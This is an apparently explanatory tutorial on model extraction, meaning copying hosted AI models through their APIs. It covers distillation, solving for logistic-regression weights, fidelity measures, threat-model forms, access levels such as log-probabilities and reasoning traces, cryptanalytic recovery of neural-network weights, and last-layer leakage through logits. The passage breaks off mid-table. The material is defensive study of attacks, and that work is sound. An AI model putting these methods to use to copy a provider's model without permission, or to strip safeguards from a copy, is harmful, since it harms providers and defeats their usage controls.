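# Model extraction: copying a hosted model through its API, and what changes when the attacker has the weights

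## What is being copied, by whom and through what access

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model through its public interface. Someone who can use the model but cannot see inside it sends it inputs, collects the outputs, and uses them to build a second model that behaves like the first. This became a practical concern in the 2010s, when Amazon, Google and others offered machine learning as a cloud service and some of them let model owners charge for each query. The same concern now applies to the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose providers complain that competitors train on their outputs.

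A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a few dozen in a simple credit score to billions in a language model. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and are set by training. Together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), they determine what the model computes, so anyone who has the file of weights has the model. A provider that wants to sell the use of a model without handing over the weights can offer it as a hosted model. The provider keeps the file on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a channel over which programs send requests and get responses. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, subject to its licence.

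A query is one request and its response. Someone who can only send queries has black-box access, and someone who has the weights has white-box access. The model under attack is called the target, and the copy is called the surrogate.

### Tokens, logits and distillation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, whose logarithms are called log-probabilities. The software uses the probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. An image classifier works in much the same way, but it scores classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and runs the calculation only once. The customer usually sees only the chosen token or class.

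The losing scores carry a good deal of information, and a technique called distillation exploits it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to squeeze a large, slow model (the teacher) into a small, cheap one (the student). Their example is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between the two tells a student something about what cars look like that the bare label "car" does not. To make such small numbers usable they added a temperature T to the softmax formula:

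q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i and q_i is the resulting probability. For example, invented logits of 10 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot give probabilities of about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005 at the ordinary setting, T = 1. At T = 5 they are roughly 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the student can now learn from all three. The student trains to match these "soft targets" at the same high temperature, then uses T = 1 after training.

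On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the usual way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected one number, its bias against the missing class. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probability the teacher assigned to 3 for images of other digits, so a teacher's outputs on some classes can reveal what it has learned about others.

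With language models, the student mostly learns from plain text. The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's responses, and trains the student on the pairs. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes extraction when an outsider does it to a hosted model without permission.

### Solving for a model with a handful of queries

Sometimes an attacker needs no training at all. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, went after the prediction services of the day, and their simplest victim was logistic regression, a workhorse method for yes-or-no predictions. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

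p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The services returned that probability along with the answer, to many decimal places. Turning the formula round gives the log-odds:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

The right-hand side is linear. With d features there are d weights and one constant to find, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, as long as each query gives an equation that doesn't follow from the others.

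A logistic regression with two features has three unknowns, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. Suppose the service returns a probability of 0.269 for the input (0, 0). The log-odds are ln(0.269/0.731) = −1, and since both features are zero, b = −1. For (1, 0) it returns 0.731, whose log-odds are +1, so w₁ − 1 = 1 and w₁ = 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.378, whose log-odds are about −0.5, so w₂ is about 0.5. The attacker now has all three parameters and can compute the model's output for other inputs without paying for more queries. For (1, 1), the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.818.

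Tramèr and colleagues trained their own models to attack. Copying their yes-or-no models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and they estimated the cost on Google's platform at under ten cents. On Amazon's live service, they copied a larger model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The cost of copying depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so a model is no more expensive to copy when its data was expensive to collect.

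The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label, without the probability. In the same study, other attacks still reached more than 99% agreement with the target for several types of model without using the probability, though some needed up to a hundred times as many queries. That would raise the cost of a ten-cent attack to at most about ten dollars, so it offers little protection.

The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that equation-solving attacks require the architecture of the target. Logistic regression has one well-known form, but a modern language model has billions of weights stacked in many layers, and its architecture is often secret. Exact recovery of neural networks is also a far harder problem, so most people who copy language models settle for less than an exact copy.

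### Three standards for a successful copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines three goals for extraction, from hardest to easiest. It first rules out the most natural goal, a surrogate with exactly the target's weights, because an attacker limited to queries can never establish that the weights match. In a common type of network, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the definitions of the three remaining goals, O is the target, Ô is the surrogate, and argmax is the class with the highest score.

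- **Functional equivalence:** Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.
- **Fidelity:** the probability that argmax Ô(x) = argmax O(x), for inputs x drawn from some distribution the attacker cares about.
- **Task accuracy:** the probability that argmax Ô(x) = y, where y is the true answer and the pairs (x, y) come from the real task.

Task accuracy is calculated without reference to the target, so a surrogate can score well on it and still be a poor copy. Suppose the surrogate and the target are each right on 90% of inputs. If their mistakes never fall on the same inputs, they agree on only 80%. If their mistakes coincide perfectly, they agree on everything. If their errors are independent and the question is yes-or-no, they agree on 82%, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A surrogate that matches this target's accuracy could therefore have a fidelity anywhere between 80%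 and 100%, while one that never errs would have a fidelity of just 90%.

High fidelity is hard to get by training, even when the attacker has the target's own training inputs and knows every detail of the training procedure. Jagielski and colleagues tested this unrealistically favorable case on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, with a target that was about 90% accurate. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.4% of the test pictures. Matching the target's random starting point and random order of training examples raised this only to 93.7%, because graphics chips introduce small variations. On pictures altered to cause mistakes, agreement was 67.1% without the matched randomness, and on random noise it was 60.2%. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on.

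The same group proved that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. In practice, a claim of equivalence rests either on an algebraic argument about how the attacker got the weights or on agreement over a large sample of inputs. Such agreement supports only a claim about fidelity.

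For language models there is seldom one right label, so researchers use scores on held-out tasks in place of accuracy and a measure of similarity between responses in place of fidelity. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods this way, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as target and an 8-billion-parameter one as surrogate. Which attack did best depended on the measure, so a claim that one method "extracts better" than another needs to specify the measure used.

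### The threat model as a form

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they have to work with. Without one, we can't say whether a defence works, but research on distillation has often lacked one. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all published defences against distillation had been tested against the same weak attacker, who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

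The table sets out the necessary information as a form with six lines. The two filled-in columns are invented cases.

| Line | What to write down | A credit-scoring model sold by the query | A chat model sold by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | What would hurt to lose | The weights of a logistic regression | Skill at programming |
| Attacker | Competitor, misuser, researcher, or someone preparing another attack | A customer who wants to start a rival service | A company training its own model |
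| Goal | Functional equivalence, fidelity or task accuracy | Functional equivalence | Task accuracy on programming problems |
| Prior knowledge | What the attacker has before the first query | The type of model and the list of features | An open-weight base model, public programming exercises |
| Budget | Queries, distinct prompts, money, time, computing power | One more query than there are features | A million queries over several months |
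| Access | Everything the interface accepts and returns | A probability to many decimal places | Text and, on request, a summary of the reasoning |

Whether an attacker needs task accuracy or fidelity mostly depends on the motive. Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers into those motivated by theft and those motivated by reconnaissance. A competitor belongs to the first group. It wants a model that performs well and has no use for the target's mistakes, so task accuracy is enough. Task accuracy is also enough for a misuser, who wants the model's abilities without the supervision, though perhaps only on a narrow set of harmful tasks. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an attacker can fine-tune an extracted model for harmful purposes, beyond the reach of the original service's access controls and usage limits. Fidelity matters to an attacker who uses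 the copy to work out how to fool the original, for example to get past a spam filter, because what fools the copy may not fool the original if the two make different mistakes.

Researchers are hard to classify. Tramèr and colleagues trained the victim models in their own accounts and reported the results to the affected services. But to the provider, their queries would have looked like anyone else's attack, so the query log alone isn't enough to decide who counts as an attacker.

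**Prior knowledge** can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a target model that read house numbers in photographs with 97.4% accuracy. An attacker who trained only on images the target had labelled reached 94.3% after 4,000 queries. A second attacker, who also had many unlabelled house-number photographs and a training method that could use them, reached 95.8% after 250 queries, a sixteenth as many. A query limit based on the first attacker's needs would not have stopped the second. For language models, the equivalent advantage is starting with a good open-weight model, which can already write grammatically, recall facts and do some programming before the attacker trains it on any of the target's responses.

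The budget line needs more than one number. Libon and colleagues separate the query budget, the total number of calls to the API, from the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are expensive to write, but resending one costs only the API fee, so an attacker with more queries than prompts can ask again wherever the first response was wrong. Libon and colleagues treat everything the attacker does offline as free, including cleaning up the responses and training the student, because the provider can't control it. Counting cleanup as free affects how defences are judged. One defence in their study alters a teacher's wording to spoil it as training material, but it tended to leave repetitive passages. Deleting those passages, which takes no extra queries, was enough to make the student clearly better than the published evaluation had suggested.

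OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A million exchanges, each with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would cost $5,000 for input and $100,000 for output. A hobbyist could not afford that, but it would be a small expense for a company that trains models. List prices also understate how much an attacker pays per usable word, because providers bill for reasoning text that the customer never sees.

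### The ladder of access

Access is the part of an attack that the provider controls most, and it can be ranked by how much the attacker gets. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues list five levels: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Language models add a level for reasoning, and access to the weights is the highest level.

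**Labels or text only.** A service must return at least this much. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is one bit per query. A language model's response can run to thousands of words, each an example of what the model would write next, so "text only" restricts an attacker much less than "label only". All six attacks in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues use this level of access.

**Log-probabilities.** Some APIs return each token's log-probability along with those of a few likely alternatives. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes legitimate uses for them, such as accepting an answer only above a chosen level of confidence and suggesting likely next words as someone types. An attacker can use them to build soft targets, and returning fewer of them may not hinder the attack much. When Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, surrogates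 trained on its top five probabilities did about as well as those trained on all 1,000.

Large providers have nonetheless been withdrawing log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they were missing and was told that models in the 3.X series no longer return them and that this is intended. OpenAI's withdrawal is less consistent. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but reports in the same post still getting some from GPT-5.1.

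An attacker who sees the **full logits**, the raw scores of every token at every step, can set up equations instead of training a copy to imitate the model. Logits contain slightly more information than the full list of probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Precision also matters. Jagielski and colleagues assumed logits computed in 64-bit arithmetic when they recovered the weights of a small network.

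**Reasoning traces.** Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer. To a developer training a student, that working is especially valuable, since it demonstrates how to break a problem down as well as what the answer is. Providers differ sharply in what they hand over:

- OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens but does not show them through the API.
- Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation offers a summary at most, leaves even that out by default on its newer models, and states that no setting returns the raw text.
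- The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the trace, and its guide to an earlier reasoning model told users outright that they could "view, display, and distill it".

Summaries reduce what an attacker gains, but by how much is disputed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that summaries and final answers are enough to copy reasoning ability if the attacker follows distillation with reinforcement learning, which here means further training by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check.

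**The weights.** Someone with the weights has the highest level of access and nothing left to extract. They can read every logit and every line of reasoning. For example, anyone running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gets the raw chain of thought, whereas OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that its hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

The order of the middle rungs is only approximate. An attacker solving for weights would prefer precise logits to any number of reasoning traces, while one training a student model to do mathematics would probably prefer the traces. The ladder also covers only outputs, and what the interface accepts can matter just as much. Libon and colleagues give the example of prefill, which lets the user write the opening words of the model's response. DeepSeek supports it, but Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus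 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Some attackers also get information that no API documentation lists. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes side channels such as response times and power consumption among an attacker's possible resources. Power consumption is mostly relevant to models that run on a device the attacker has.

### Other things people call model theft

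Three other attacks are also regularly called model extraction. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text it memorised during training, such as somebody's e-mail address. In system-prompt theft, the attacker recovers the hidden instructions a company has given a model to make it, say, a customer-service assistant. In the third, an intruder breaks into the servers and steals the weights.

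The literature does not distinguish between these. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) groups replicas, memorised training data and leaked system prompts under one heading, model extraction and intellectual property. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the label "Model theft/exfiltration" for copying by repeated API queries, although exfiltration usually means smuggling files out. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "reverse engineering" for attacks on several different parts of a model. Even in its narrower sense, "extraction" covers two things, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls functionality extraction (copying behaviour) and component extraction (recovering weights or design).

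The distinction matters because the same defences don't work against all of them. A company might list "model theft" in its risk register, and its security team might encrypt the weight files, cut the number of staff who can open them, and mark the risk as dealt with. Those are good measures against an intruder, but they do nothing about a customer who collects a million responses, because the service runs the model for every paying customer. If the team had instead imposed rate limits and switched off log-probabilities, those measures would not stop an intruder from copying the weight files, since that doesn't require sending any queries.

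Copying a model takes many responses, but a little output can be enough to expose private training data or a system prompt. A single response containing a patient's record is a breach, and even a limit of ten queries an hour would allow it. For training data, the remedies are to remove private material and duplicates, since memorisation increases with the number of times a text occurs in training. For system prompts, the study *Just Ask* (2026) assumes an attacker with only ordinary chat access, who tries several approaches and checks whether the results agree. Hiding logits does not hinder that attacker. A company does better to assume that the prompt will leak and to keep passwords and trade secrets out of it.

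*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts copying a model's behaviour, extracting training data and stealing prompts all as model extraction. But it gives each its own formula and family of defences, which somewhat weakens the case for a shared name. Only the formula for copying behaviour involves training a surrogate. Under the other two, training-data extraction succeeds when an output is close enough to a real training example, and prompt theft succeeds when the reconstructed prompt resembles the original and makes the model behave the same way.

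Copying a model can sometimes also expose its training data. Some older types of model store a selection of their training examples as part of their parameters. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted one that read handwritten digits, they also recovered recognisable training images. Protecting the parameters of such a model is the same task as protecting its data, though for most other models the two are separate.

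A provider that has identified the threat correctly can still misjudge its defences. Liu and colleagues sort extraction defences by purpose: detecting suspicious queries, making responses less useful for training, planting a signal that a surrogate will inherit, and testing whether a suspect model descends from the target. They decline to combine these into one score because success at one isn't evidence of success at the others. For example, an inherited signal may let a provider prove where a surrogate came from without making the surrogate any less capable.

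## Estimating what it takes to recover exact parameters

An attacker can solve for a logistic regression's weights with a handful of queries because its log-odds are linear in the inputs. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces that meet at sharp corners, and an attacker who finds the corners can solve for their weights too. Researchers have done this, in whole or in part, for networks with up to about a million parameters. Their methods rely on conditions that a language model's API doesn't offer, so an assessor has to check whether those conditions hold, not just how large the network is.

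### The kink that each unit leaves

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, as logistic regression does, and passes the result, z, through an activation function. Most of this research assumes the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which outputs zero when z is negative and z itself when z is positive.

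Here is a network with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1) + 0.5

The unit is off up to x = 0.5, so the output stays at 0.5. Beyond that point, the output rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who can't see the formula can find this with five queries. The answers f(0) = 0.5 and f(0.25) = 0.5 lie on a flat line, while f(1) = 3.5 and f(2) = 9.5 lie on the line 6x − 2.5. The two lines meet at (0.5, 0.5). A fifth query, at x = 0.5, also returns 0.5, so the attacker can be fairly sure that there is only one kink between x = 0.25 and x = 1.

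The attacker now knows where the kink is, that the slope changes by 6 there, and that the constant is 0.5. But no number of queries can show that the 6 came from 3 times 2, because 6·max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.5 and 1·max(0, 6x − 3) + 0.5 give the same output for every x. The attacker doesn't need to know, since either formula is a perfect copy.

A change to the weights that leaves every output the same, such as rescaling a unit by a positive constant, is a symmetry of the network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists others: reordering the units in a layer, merging two identical units, and deleting a unit whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. "Exact" recovery can therefore only mean finding one member of a large family of networks with identical outputs. If the service returns only labels, the family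 is larger, because adding the same amount to every class's score, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, doesn't change which class scores highest.

Multiplying a unit's weights by a negative number is not a symmetry, and this caused trouble for years. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), the function above also equals 6·max(0, 0.5 − x) + 6x − 2.5, which is a unit facing the other way plus a straight line. With a single unit, the attacker sees that the output is flat on the left and concludes that the unit is off there. In a larger network, other units add slope on both sides of the kink, so the kink alone doesn't show on which side the unit is off. The inputs to the next layer remain unknown until the attacker determines this sign for every unit in the layer, and a layer of 256 units has 2^256 possible combinations of signs.

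Computers also round, so no practical attack matches the outputs perfectly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore call a copy g of a model f (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

Pr( |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for inputs x from a stated set. The error ε measures how close the copy is, and δ is the share of inputs on which it may do worse.

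### From one hidden layer to eight

With many inputs, the kink becomes a flat surface that cuts through the input space, and the slope becomes a gradient, a list with one slope per input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) considers services that explain their decisions by showing how much each input mattered, which can amount to returning the gradient. The attacker searches along a random line through the input space for places where the gradient changes, and at each one subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The difference is one hidden unit's list of weights, multiplied by its outgoing weight and possibly with the wrong sign. A second step solves for the signs. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and no more hidden units than inputs. An attacker who sees only ordinary outputs can estimate each gradient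 by making small changes to the inputs, but this multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of inputs.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov turned this into a working attack on deeper networks. They compared a network to a block cipher, which also alternates secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones, and borrowed the cryptanalyst's habit of feeding in pairs of nearly identical inputs. Their attack goes through the network layer by layer:

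1. Search along random lines for kinks.
2. At each kink, measure the change in slope along different inputs. If it is 6 along the first input and 12 along the second, the second weight is twice the size of the first.
3. Group the kinks by unit. Kinks from the same first-layer unit give matching ratios, while kinks from deeper layers give ratios that don't match anything.
4. Find the sign of each unit.
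5. Use the recovered layer to calculate what enters the next one, and start again.

Deeper layers are harder because the attacker no longer controls their inputs directly. For a given input, about half the units in the previous layer are off, and the weights attached to them don't affect the output. The attacker therefore has to find several kinks for the same unit and combine the weights recovered from each. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which was too large to recover the third, so the attack refines each layer before moving on. Newer attacks, such as the one in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), follow much the same sequence.

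Extracting the largest network in the 2020 experiments took about 30 queries per weight. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues had used fewer than half as many queries on a network of the same shape, but the extracted copy's output could be off by about 34, compared with roughly 0.00000004 for the 2020 attack. Nearly all the weights in that network were in the first layer, where the attacker fully controls the inputs. The general method for finding the signs in deeper layers was still to try every combination.

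Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need for that exhaustive search. At a kink, their attacker nudges the input in the direction that affects the target unit most, and then in the opposite direction. ReLU blocks the nudge from reaching the output through the unit when the unit is off, so the larger change usually marks the "on" side. Other units disturb any single measurement, so the attack takes a vote over 200 kinks. In the five middle layers of their largest network, the first vote was wrong for 3 of 1,280 units, and the method had already marked all three as doubtful. The running time grows as a power of the number of units (polynomial time), whereas trying every combination doubles the work with each extra unit (exponential time).

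However, the experiment covered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that it assumed the sizes of the weights were known, although the available method for finding them had in practice stalled after the third layer. They found that the method failed because some units in deep layers yielded too few independent equations, and because kinks from still deeper layers could be mistaken for kinks of the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they ran a complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. The larger of these networks has about 25,000 parameters, but only 513 of them lie beyond the first layer. This result is a better guide than the million-parameter figure to what a complete attack on a deep network had achieved by then.

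### When the service returns only a label

When the API returns labels without scores, the attacker can't measure a slope, and an input can cross a kink without its label changing. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore had to work from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label flips. They experimented on networks with at most four hidden units.

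*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how to locate kinks from the boundary's shape. Within each linear piece of the network, the boundary between "dog" and "car" is flat, and it changes direction where it crosses a kink. The attacker follows the boundary until it bends. Each bend gives the same kind of information as a kink in the scores, though bends are much rarer.

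They tested the parts of this attack on a network with 832 hidden units, but took several shortcuts. The attack on each layer assumed perfect copies of all earlier layers. The software calculated gradients from the target's own formula, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate them through queries. The running time leaves out sorting about a million bends by unit, which would have taken weeks with a naive method.

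| Work | What the attacker sees | Largest network | Queries and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Gradients and outputs | One hidden layer of h units, d inputs | Order of h log h queries with gradients, dh log h without | Functional equivalence, in theory |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 64-bit output | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | About 3 million queries (2^21.5), under an hour | Output error at most about 2^−25 |
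| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 64-bit outputs | 1,249,802 parameters, eight hidden layers | 200 kinks per unit in the middle layers, about 30 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Labels | 935,370 parameters, four hidden layers | About 16 hours for the weights and 8.5 for the signs on 256 cores, without sorting | Usually 18 or more correct bits per weight |
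| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 64-bit output | About 25,000 parameters, eight hidden layers | Polynomial time | Complete attack, error at most 0.036% on 73% of inputs |

The two networks of about a million parameters also classified about 52% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the best models exceeded 99%. Both networks used only fully connected layers, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

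Researchers disagree about how well the label-only attack scales. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that a single always-on unit can stop it, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with depth.

Work in 2026 has eased the other restrictions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting by several orders of magnitude, and its tests include LeNet-5, a small image network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) combines the steps of the label-only attack into one. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the target's architecture. An assessor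 shouldn't count on a secret architecture to protect a small model.

### Networks that resist chosen queries

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are ReLU networks that no efficient attacker can recover, even by querying any input and seeing the exact numerical output. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs nobody can efficiently tell from random ones without a secret key, even after choosing the inputs. A ReLU network with a fixed number of layers can compute such a function, with the key hidden in its weights. An attacker who learned to predict the network's outputs could tell the function from a random one, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. The attacker therefore can't even get the average squared error below a small constant,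 let alone recover the network exactly.

This doesn't contradict the successful attacks, because the theorem shows that some networks are hard to extract, while the attacks work only on networks where every important unit switches on and off somewhere the search can reach and the resulting equations are independent of each other. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues expect ordinary training to produce such networks, and they exclude networks built to resist extraction. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a network that computes a pseudorandom function must fail at least one of these conditions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had already argued that ordinary networks were likely to be vulnerable, since cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs and nobody designs neural networks for that purpose.

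Other hardness results assume a weaker attacker. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, showed that even a network with one hidden layer is hard to learn from random inputs with slightly noisy outputs. Efficient methods exist for such networks when the attacker can choose the inputs and see exact outputs. API customers choose their inputs, so a theorem about random inputs gives a provider little assurance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly cautions that a related theorem doesn't imply that practical networks are unlearnable. An assessor can't infer from any of these theorems that a particular trained model is safe.

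### Would the methods work on a transformer?

Current language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process the numbers for each token separately. Many use smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which are not piecewise linear. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered piecewise linearity the only assumption their attack could not drop.

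That obstacle is now smaller, because a smooth unit still bends the output, though more gradually. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, measured this curvature in small image transformers. With 8,193 queries to a block with 64 inputs, they recovered the directions of its first-layer weights with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect. These correspond to angles of about 20 to 23 degrees, far from exact. With a replacement block built from the recovered directions, the image classifier still gave the same answer as the original more than 92% of the time. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a block with 8,192 inputs would take about 134 million.

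Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked the gated blocks that many language models use, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums. They found the signs by querying each input x and its negative, −x. Half the difference between the two outputs doesn't depend on the unknown signs, but half the sum does, so the attacker can solve for the sizes first and then the signs. On six layers from Qwen, an open-weight language model, the median error was below one part in 100,000.

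Both attacks feed numbers directly into a block and read what comes out. An API customer can do neither, because the customer's input passes through the earlier layers before it reaches the block, and the block's output passes through all the later layers before the customer sees anything. Shi and Fu describe working back from a model's final output to the output of an inner block as an unsolved problem.

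For **attention**, the results are mostly theoretical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, from exact numerical outputs. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), the number of queries grows with the square of the input dimension, and the extension to a transformer with one layer, rather than the dozens in a large language model, assumes that the attacker already has a way to learn the feed-forward part.

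**Numerical precision** is another difficulty. Suppose the one-unit network from earlier returned its output in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 0.5, bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart. At x = 0.501 the output should be 0.506, but it is rounded to 0.5078, so the attacker calculates a slope of 7.8 instead of 6. Increasing x by 0.1 instead of 0.001 would give nearly the right slope here, but in a network with thousands of units a step that large would cross other kinks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of reading weights from a chip's power consumption, rules out the query-based attacks for its 16-bit image networks partly for this reason.

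Low precision isn't a reliable defence, though. When Shi and Fu ran blocks in lower-precision formats, the median error rose to between 0.3% and 4.6% and no run recovered every stored weight, but the copies still behaved much like the originals. Rounding and added noise spoiled Hasan and Vassilev's attack only until they adjusted the step size.

**Text** is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Every attack so far changes the input by tiny amounts, and a customer can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't submit a word a thousandth of the way between them. Even the label-only attack, which needs very little output, needs continuous inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed transformers and text inputs as open problems. Outputs are also difficult to use, because a service that samples its tokens gives different answers to the same prompt. Estimating a probability of one half to within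 about 0.001 would take around 250,000 repetitions. Log-probabilities avoid that repetition where an API returns them, and researchers have used them to recover a language model's last layer, though not the layers beneath it.

A model's size alone would not rule out the attack. If 30 queries per weight were enough for a model with 70 billion parameters, the attacker would need 2.1 trillion queries. With one input token and one output token per query, the attack would cost about $126 million at OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, which a government could afford. These assumptions strongly favor the attacker, because the figure of 30 comes from a network with one hidden layer and exact numerical access.

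### What an assessor can conclude

For a frontier model that accepts text and returns text, an assessor can reasonably treat recovery of the full weights through the API as beyond any published method. That conclusion depends on the interface, and some changes should prompt a new assessment:

- The API starts to accept raw numerical vectors in place of tokens, or to return unrounded scores.
- The provider splits the model between its own servers and customers' devices, so that customers can query an inner block directly. Hasan and Vassilev name this kind of deployment as one where their attack could apply.
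- Someone publishes a way to infer the output of an inner block from the model's final output.

The same provider may host small models, such as a fraud detector that takes a list of numbers and returns a score to many decimal places. If such a model is a fully connected ReLU network with one or two hidden layers, the assessor should assume that a determined customer can copy it almost exactly within hours. Returning gradients as explanations makes copying easier. Returning only labels makes it harder, but after the results of 2024 to 2026, that is no longer enough reason to call the weights secret.

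For the frontier model, the more pressing risk is that a competitor trains a surrogate on its answers, which requires none of its weights.

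## Checking what an API reveals besides its answers

Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large hosted language model, but in early 2024 two research groups showed that OpenAI's API revealed information about the last layer. They didn't train a surrogate model and needed only linear algebra and the scores the API returned with each token. OpenAI and Google have since blocked the cheap version of this attack, but an assessor still needs to understand it because a single convenient API option was enough to make it possible.

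### Why the scores give away the last layer

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's hidden size, or width, and is often a few thousand. The last layer converts the hidden state h into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more. It does so by multiplying h by a matrix W, which has one row per token:

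logits = W·h

There are far more logits than numbers in the hidden state, so the logits can't vary freely. Here is an invented model with a vocabulary of five and a hidden size of two, with its logits for three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (2, −1) | Prompt C, h = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
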